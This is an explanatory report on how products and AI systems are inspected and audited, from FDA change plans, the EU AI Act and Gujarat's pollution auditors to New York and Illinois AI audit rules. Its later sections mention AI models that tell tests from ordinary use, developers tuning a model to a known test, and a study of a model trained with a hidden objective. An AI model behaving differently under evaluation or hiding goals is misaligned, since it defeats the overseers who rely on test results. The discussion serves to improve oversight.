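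Now suppose the shop connects a tool that lets the agent issue gift vouchers. The refund limit still passes every test, but the agent can give an angry customer a £500 voucher. Similarly, the relief valve at Flixborough would have opened at 11 bar as designed, but the new pipe could fail at a lower pressure. A list of the components that the refund evidence depends on might not reveal the problem, because nobody could have included the voucher tool before it existed. But Srivastava treats any expansion of an agent's authority as a reason to reassess, so his scheme would work if someone recognised that issuing vouchers is a way of giving customers money.

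Here the shop can reason from the design, as an engineer would. If it puts refunds and vouchers under one £100 limit on the server, it knows the most the agent can give a customer, however the model behaves. Change control therefore works better for an AI system's permissions than for its behaviour within them.

The shop may not know about the largest changes. If it rents the model from a developer and always uses the latest version, the developer can replace the model at any time, and the shop's record will show no change. To prevent this, the shop would need a contract that fixes the version or guarantees enough notice of an update to repeat its tests.

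## Medical software and European product law: approved change plans and monitoring after sale

A chemical company reviews a modification to its plant shortly before making it, but the FDA lets makers of medical software submit some modifications for review years ahead, before they have sold the first version. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates risky AI systems much like lifts, toys and medical devices, has a similar exemption. Both arrangements adapt product-safety law, which assumes that a product stays the same after approval.

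### How regulators oversee an ordinary product

Before selling an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, the manufacturer must show a regulator or an approved assessor that the design is safe for a stated purpose. Inspectors periodically visit the factory to check its quality system, the procedures for controlling designs, suppliers, tests and complaints. Once hospitals are using the pump, the manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the regulator can seek a recall. Unlike meat inspectors, who examine every carcass, device inspectors do not examine every pump. One assessment of the design can cover 100,000 pumps, as long as the factory keeps making them alike.

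AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market by the same routes as other medical devices. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. About 96% had gone through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most of the others used De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Only 21 had gone through premarket approval, which is for the riskiest devices and requires the most evidence.

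The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. If the manufacturer later needs to change it, the agency generally requires another submission. A pump maker may redesign its product every few years, but a software company might want to retrain a diagnostic model every few months. The company would have to apply each time or leave the model exposed to drift, and the regulator has no change to review when nobody has modified the product.

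### What a change plan contains

The FDA proposed a solution in 2019, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and the agency reviews the two together. If the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described there without applying again. The latest version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out in August 2025 and recommends three parts:

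1. A description of the planned modifications, such as retraining on images from new scanners.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* adds that the protocol must set the acceptance criteria in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications.

If a company wants to make a change that its plan does not cover, the ordinary rules apply. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not give general permission to let a device keep learning on its own, replace the model at will, or sell the device for a new purpose.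 A plan also does not cover an update that fails the acceptance criteria.

### An update to a lung scan reader

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This scarring of the lungs is hard to tell apart from more than 200 other lung diseases. When scans are inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the program, with a change plan, through the De Novo route.

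*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model of a different type, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two models' results. If the lung capacity is missing, the program uses version 1. This is a substantial engineering change, so a change plan can evidently cover more than routine retraining.

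The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 that the program found, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it correctly cleared.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Minimum for approval | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 patients) | 44.6% (37 patients) | Above 30% | 10 percentage points |
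| Specificity | 86.6% (188 patients) | 88.0% (191 patients) | Above 80% | 10 percentage points |

Version 2 met every requirement. The two versions gave the same answer for 290 patients, and the counts imply that version 2 was right about eight of the other ten. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in nine. The study is therefore good evidence that the update did not seriously worsen the software's performance on these patients, but weak evidence that it improved it.

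If the company compared each version only with the one before, a margin of ten points could let small losses add up over several updates. The fixed minimum prevents this. To show at the usual 5% significance level that sensitivity is above 30%, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than version 1 found.

The test has other weaknesses. Company staff took part in the study, and the 300 patients were the ones the company had used to get version 1 authorised. The more updates a company tries on the same patients, the more likely it is that one will pass because it happens to suit them. The patients' records also came from registries and trials that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018. Passing shows that version 2 is no worse than version 1 on past patients, but only monitoring in hospitals can show whether either version still works well on today's patients.

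Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention that a version of Fibresolve can also predict which patients with scarred lungs will die. The company could not use its change plan to start selling the program for that purpose, even if the code stayed the same, because predicting death is a new intended use.

Few manufacturers have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that of 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 had a plan, or 5.4%. The research team, led by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis, called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Some may have no significant changes in mind, and others may find another 510(k) application easier than predicting what they will want to change.

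The team also checked each plan for four elements: a list of modifications, a test protocol, an impact assessment and a way of telling users. It found all four in 72% of the plans. A way of telling users was among the elements most often missing, although a hospital needs to know when an update arrives to interpret its own control charts.

### Conformity assessment and notified bodies

The European AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. These are either AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, or AI for uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams.

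Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For many medical devices, a notified body takes part in the assessment. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often commercial testing companies, that national authorities designate to assess products. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

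But for most of the listed uses, the provider assesses itself. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of that part of the Act, shows that only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body. Even their providers can avoid one if they follow official standards in full. A company selling a credit-scoring model would therefore assess its own model and declare that it meets the Act's requirements. National authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the model before it is used to score applicants.

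### Substantial modification

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system as an example and says that the modified system should count as new.

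Article 43 contains the European counterpart of the American change plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The general definition of a substantial change also excludes planned changes, so a provider could plan for ordinary retraining too.

In the US, an FDA reviewer approves the plan for future changes before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, a provider that assesses itself also approves its own plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. A vendor of hiring software could write "periodic retraining to maintain performance" and treat almost any change as planned, at least until an authority objected.

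CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses cases near the boundary of what counts as a substantial modification. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes the paper. In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose which employees to promote and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or uses the system for all its vacancies. The retailer can change who gets an interview by moving the cut-off in a settings menu, without changing any code.

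CERRE also describes a hospital with AI systems from four vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk of dying after surgery. The second uses this estimate to advise on anaesthetic. The third monitors patients on the ward and sounds an alarm sooner for those with a high estimate, and the fourth uses the third's results to allocate beds. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the ward alarm was designed around the old estimates and may now sound too late for some patients. The vendors may all have followed the rules, but nobody has assessed the four systems together.

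Small updates can also add up to a substantial change, as they can with the shop's refund agent. CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking for this periodically. Such a check would resemble the update to a chemical plant's hazard analysis that OSHA requires every five years. CERRE also warns against defining "substantial" so broadly that, to avoid another assessment, companies stop improving their systems.

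### Monitoring, incident reports and the new dates

Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as they are in use, following a plan included in the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for these plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template. This gives providers flexibility, but an inspector comparing two hiring systems may find that one vendor tracks error rates for each group of applicants and the other counts complaints.

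Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days and sooner for deaths. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper adds that many of the terms are vague or undefined. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance lists significant drops in accuracy among the malfunctions that could lead to a serious incident. Providers can report such drops only if they measure accuracy, so the incident rule depends on the monitoring rule.

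In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems until standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

| Rule | Date now in force | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 | Binding template due by 2 February 2026 |
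| High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The duties to monitor and report in the first row seem to bind almost nobody until December 2027. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until then.

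Many older systems will remain outside the rules after that. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling the same model. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and stay exempt as long as it made no significant design changes, however much the jobs and applicants changed. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason not to update old models, which are the most exposed to drift.

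### Evidence from practice

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan. If the review relied on public documents, as such reviews often must, it may have missed plans that makers did not publish. Having a plan also doesn't prove that anyone monitors the tool, so the share of tools actually monitored could be higher or lower than 9%. Still, for most of these tools, a hospital or patient probably cannot find out how the maker would notice a decline in performance. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA later discussed monitoring plans for detecting data drift in its 2025 draft guidance.

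Recalls and reports of harm are rare for AI devices. IntuitionLabs summarises studies in which about 5% had ever had an adverse event report and 5% to 6% had been recalled, mostly because of software bugs. One possible explanation is that the devices are very safe. Another is that many are new. Dabek's team counted 794 authorised since 2023, equal to about half the number on the FDA's list in September 2026. A third is that the reporting system was designed for products that fail visibly. A nurse notices when a pump stops, but a doctor may take a tumour missed by a program for an ordinary difficult case and not discover the error for months, if ever.

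The 60 extra mistakes a week in the control chart example might be spread over dozens of doctors, each of whom sees one or two and has no reason to suspect a change. A bug that crashes the program would probably be reported within days. Recall figures are therefore a better measure of crashes than of declining accuracy, a weakness they share with the injury rate at Texas City.

Europe has little practical experience so far, partly because its assessors were not ready. When it proposed the postponement, the European Commission cited delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, and the European Union gave similar reasons in the final regulation. As a stopgap, notified bodies that already assess medical devices and other regulated products may also assess the AI in them, provided that their independence and competence have been checked. They must apply for designation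 under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for medical AI take effect. Each applicant must state which kinds of AI it can assess, using a list of codes that includes generative systems and AI agents. Bodies whose experience is in testing devices such as pumps may have to hire staff before they can credibly claim to assess either kind.

### Products without a fixed purpose

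Under product law, a product's safety is judged against its intended purpose. An assessor can test software that reads lung scans because its maker has said what it is for, which patients it suits and what counts as a mistake. A general-purpose model can summarise a novel, write code or compare job applicants, and no single error rate covers all three. CERRE observes that such a system usually has no initial conformity assessment to define its purpose, and so no baseline for judging whether a later change is substantial.

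One reply is to regulate each use. Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role. The tool has a fixed purpose, so an assessor can test whether it ranks applicants accurately and treats groups alike. The company will need help from the developer, and since the 2026 amendment the Act has specified what the developer must supply: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But developers can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one.

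Regulating AI by its use works less well when nobody builds a product for that use. In another of CERRE's cases, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and people in the personnel department start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. They still rank the candidates themselves, but the summaries may determine whom they consider. If this counts as a high-risk use, many ordinary employers will become providers of high-risk AI without realising it. If it does not, applicants lose the Act's protection because the employer bought a general tool instead of a specialised one. The developer may be unable to tell which customers use its model this way.

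The other reply is to put duties on the developer whatever the model is used for. The Act does this for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for reporting incidents involving these models: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These duties don't depend on an intended purpose, since a stolen model is dangerous whatever its owner meant it for.

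The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, also supervises many of the products that developers build on their own models. The 2026 amendment lets the Office enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and order a company to give it access to a system. The Office can also have a product withdrawn from the market and fine a company for each day it obstructs an inspection. These powers are close to those of a factory inspector, although the amendment does not station anyone at a company permanently.

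The two replies cover different harms. A developer can protect a model's weights and test whether the model helps people make weapons. A hospital or its software vendor, rather than the developer, can set the acceptable error rate for screening nurses at that hospital, but the hospital and vendor cannot examine how the developer trained the model. The objection therefore does not rule out product regulation for AI, but it shows that duties on one party are not enough. It remains strongest where a use has no identifiable owner.

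AI agents make such uses more likely. A manager might ask an agent to plan a reorganisation of the sales team, and the agent might rank the employees by performance as one step. The Act lists evaluating employees as a high-risk use, but neither the developer nor the manager chose it as a purpose. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to linked and agentic systems whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. An inspector applying that rule could not rely on the developer's stated purpose for the agent and would have to read its logs.

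## Pollution inspection in Gujarat: who pays the inspector and who uses the findings

European manufacturers choose and pay the notified bodies that assess their products. Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, hire their pollution auditors on similar terms. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there in which four economists tested how far these terms distorted the auditors' reports and whether other terms would produce more honest ones. Their evidence is unusually strong because they randomly chose which plants would get the new terms and later measured the pollution independently.

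### Auditors hired by the plant

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with the results of the Board's inspections, ordered the plants most likely to pollute to also submit a yearly audit. An audit team of four visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons. It samples the waste water and the boiler's chimney gases, then reports to the plant and the Board.

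The court tried to keep the auditors honest. They needed relevant degrees and a new certificate from the Board every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports, and it could close a polluting plant or have its electricity cut off.

But each plant still chose its own auditor and negotiated the price. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, about $480 at the time, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the samples they reported. Auditors, plants and the Board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the Board gave them only a cursory review.

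### Four changes to the auditors' terms

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 for new terms in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. There were four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
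3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of a sample of an inspector's results, made to test the inspector. The colleges' staff came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

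Δ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings.

Each auditor's score on a pollutant was their reading minus the college's, divided by the standard deviation for that pollutant. For one measure of organic matter in waste water, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was 203, so an auditor who reported 28 where the college found 150 would score −0.6. The overall score was the mean of two averages, one for water pollutants and one for air pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

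Checking one reading in five is enough to make faking risky. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 89% chance of facing at least one. A single mismatch proves little, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day, but those changes don't explain why an auditor's readings would be too low on average.

The changes also supported one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work. Back-checks would have less effect if plants could keep choosing auditors known to be lenient, and a randomly assigned auditor would still need enough money to take the samples.

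### False reports and real pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old terms, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two groups. Particulates are the soot and dust in chimney gases.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
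| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93% of chimneys met the particulate limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that auditors picked figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

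Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more pollution where the new terms applied, so the new terms did more than attract better auditors. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

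About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new terms, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Almost all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants.

The Board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors measured pollution between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off a utility in under 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A truthful report therefore had little consequence for a slightly dirty plant but could shut down a very dirty one.

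The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors reported more honestly, because the pollution estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old terms that had extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated improvement to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

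### More visits, chosen at random

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested whether the Board's own inspectors would achieve more by visiting more often (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that random visits found fewer extreme violators. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections targeted by the Board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The Board did this with poor information about the plants, and better information would have helped it further.

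Random assignment improved the audits because it stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors. Plants did not hire the Board's inspectors, so sending those inspectors to random plants mostly wasted their knowledge of where the pollution was.

Random inspections can still work well. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied California's workplace safety agency, which randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In 2012 they compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not selected. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries in the following years, and their injury claims cost 26% less. The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or put firms out of business.

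It is unlikely that employers discouraged workers from claiming for small injuries instead of making the work safer. That should have raised the average cost of the remaining claims, but the two estimates, taken at face value, imply that the average claim became about 18% cheaper.

The two results are compatible because the studies compared different things. The Californian study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, while the Indian study added inspections at plants the Board could already inspect. Californian inspectors could also require employers to fix ordinary hazards, such as an unguarded saw, whereas the Gujarat Board reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme cases. Neither study measured the risk of a rare disaster, and a low injury rate is a poor guide to that risk, as Texas City showed.

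### Monitors with and without consequences

Monitors installed in chimneys can replace occasional visits with continuous readings. Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, working with Anant Sudarshan and the Board, studied these monitors in Surat. In the first trial, plants that installed them did not detectably reduce their emissions. The Board could see the readings but did not base its penalties on them.

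In 2019 the Board began using the data to run a market in particulate emissions for about half of 317 plants, chosen at random. A plant in the market needed a permit for every kilogram it emitted, and the Board limited the number of permits. Plants could trade permits, and those that ended up with too few lost money. The other plants had the same monitors but stayed under the old rules. Emissions were 20% to 30% lower at the plants in the market than at the others, so the improvement came from attaching a financial cost to high readings rather than from monitoring alone.

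### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that score or select job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The auditor must not have helped build or distribute the tool, but the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

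The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that selects applicants, this is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median in place of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

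For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. The team could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software counts as an automated decision tool. It used the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it.

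*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of more than a year that found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, though an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. The city had no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could verify the figures they had copied from it.

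Most of the published ratios were above the four-fifths threshold from American employment guidelines, but missing data could change many of them. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.9, which passes. Another 200 applicants left the question about sex blank, and the tool selected 50 of them. If all 200 were women, the ratio would be 0.77, which fails. If 100 were women and 100 were men, and the tool selected 25 from each group, it would be 0.91. An auditor who leaves these applicants out may therefore miss bias even if the calculations are correct.

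In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, and called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The second review was in effect a back-check of the department, although both sides only read documents and did not test the hiring tools.

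The department had also relied on complaints to decide where to look, but it received only two in two years. When the comptroller's investigators called the city's helpline 12 times about the law, operators sent only three of the calls to the right place. Complaints are a poor guide because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their firm carries out bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

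### Audits of the largest AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of companies that build the most advanced AI models (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The annual audits begin in 2028. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

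Each developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own plan, and assesses its internal controls. The Senate's text does not expressly require the auditor to decide whether the plan is good enough, as a meat inspector would.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the Senate's text forbids making the fee depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from openly buying a favourable report, but it can still replace a strict auditor with a more accommodating one the following year, and auditors will know this. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness, even though it limited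 consecutive audits, which the Illinois text does not.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are understandable when the documents describe how to steal or misuse a model, but they may leave a second auditor with little of the first one's evidence to examine.

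The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and sends the redacted report to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Senate's text gives the state no power to halt a model because of an auditor's findings.

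California chose a voluntary system, in which no developer has to hire an independent verifier. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes a law, signed in September 2026, that gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organizations that file misleading reports or have serious conflicts of interest. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

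An early draft of the law gave developers a stronger reason to take part. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. That would have made a lenient certificate very valuable. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but does not have to accept its conclusion.

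The verification organizations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee does not depend on the result. In Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for the measurements. California's agency could ask what a competent assessment costs and treat unusually low fees as a reason to investigate.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the government test advanced AI models. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them. The Illinois text allows federal rules to replace it, but only if they also require independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own.

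| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old terms | Plant | Plant | The Board, seldom in practice | Closure or loss of utilities |
| Gujarat, new terms | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Colleges that repeat 20% of readings | Closure or loss of utilities |
| New York City | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | City department that reads published summaries | No penalty under this law |
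| Illinois | Developer | Developer | No routine second audit | Fines for breaking the law or the developer's own plan |
| California | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | State agency that can remove the auditor's designation | No penalty under this law |

### Paying and assigning AI auditors

Gujarat's payment rules don't depend on a particular technology, so a state could apply them to AI audits. In Illinois, the Senate's text already makes each large developer pay a share of what it costs the state to administer the law. The state could collect auditors' fees the same way, set them high enough for thorough work, and assign the auditors itself.

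Random assignment would be harder because there are few large developers and few people qualified to audit them. If only three firms can do the work, a developer will soon know all of them, and an auditor who hopes to work for that developer in another role still has a reason to be lenient. Auditors would also need time to learn how a company trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors must first do this kind of learning, as financial auditors do. Having few auditors might help because each has more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

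### When a second measurement should agree

A back-check works only if two honest inspectors would get similar results. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures to measure a quantity that existed whether or not anyone measured it. Only some AI audits are like this.

| What the auditor reports | Possible back-check | Should the two results agree? |
|---|---|---|
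| Particulates in a chimney | Sample the same chimney ten days later | On average, over many readings |
| Impact ratio of a hiring tool | Recalculate it from the same applicant records | Exactly, but both will share any error in the records |
| Score on a fixed set of questions | Run the questions again on the same model version | Closely |
| Whether a model can help to build a weapon | Have another team test it | Only if both teams are equally skilled |
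| Whether a developer's internal controls are adequate | Have another auditor review them | Only if both apply the same standard |

For a fixed set of questions, a back-check of an AI model can be better than one of a chimney, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model, while a chimney's emissions change within ten days. If an auditor reports that a model answered 60% of 500 questions correctly, a second run should rarely differ by more than six percentage points, even though the model's answers may vary between runs. A much larger gap would suggest a mistake, a false report or a different model. The state would need to make the developer keep the tested version and its settings, and give the second team access to both.

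Tests of dangerous abilities are less repeatable because the result depends on the tester. If one team gets a model to complete 10% of a set of difficult laboratory tasks and another reaches 40%, the first team may have been dishonest, or it may have written worse instructions and given the model fewer tools. The higher result is better evidence of what the model can do, since the model did complete those tasks. But if both teams get similarly low results, the model may lack the ability, or both teams may have missed the same way of bringing it out.

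A regulator could prescribe the instructions, tools and time for each test. Back-checks would then show whether auditors had followed the procedure honestly, but not whether the procedure was any good. A developer that knew the procedure in advance could also prepare the model for it.

Judgements about internal controls are even harder to check. Two accountants can honestly disagree about whether a company's board receives enough information, as the urologists in the study of medical scribes disagreed about which warnings mattered. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second auditor might teach them to guess what the second auditor will write. A regulator could still back-check the facts behind a judgement, such as whether the developer ran a promised test before release, who approved the result and when.

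Another way to test an auditor is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an inspector's employer secretly changes the thing inspected. They considered back-checks a good substitute, since a factory's pollution varies on its own. For AI, planting a fault may be more practical. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which could not examine the model's weights or training data, failed.

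That experiment tested the teams' skill but not their honesty, because the teams knew there was something to find and had nothing to gain by hiding it. To test honesty, a regulator would have to plant a fault in an ordinary audit without the auditor's knowledge. The regulator would probably need the developer's help, and the developer is the client a dishonest auditor would want to please.

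## Volkswagen and emissions tests: products that behave differently when inspected

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a chimney's emissions don't depend on who is measuring them. But from 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose software turned the pollution controls fully on during official tests and weakened them in ordinary driving. The cars passed their laboratory tests for years before researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Many AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use, which makes good test results harder to interpret.

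### Three diesels on the road

In the standard American emissions test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory and follows a schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The schedule is public and always the same, so laboratories can compare their results. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited these cars to 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

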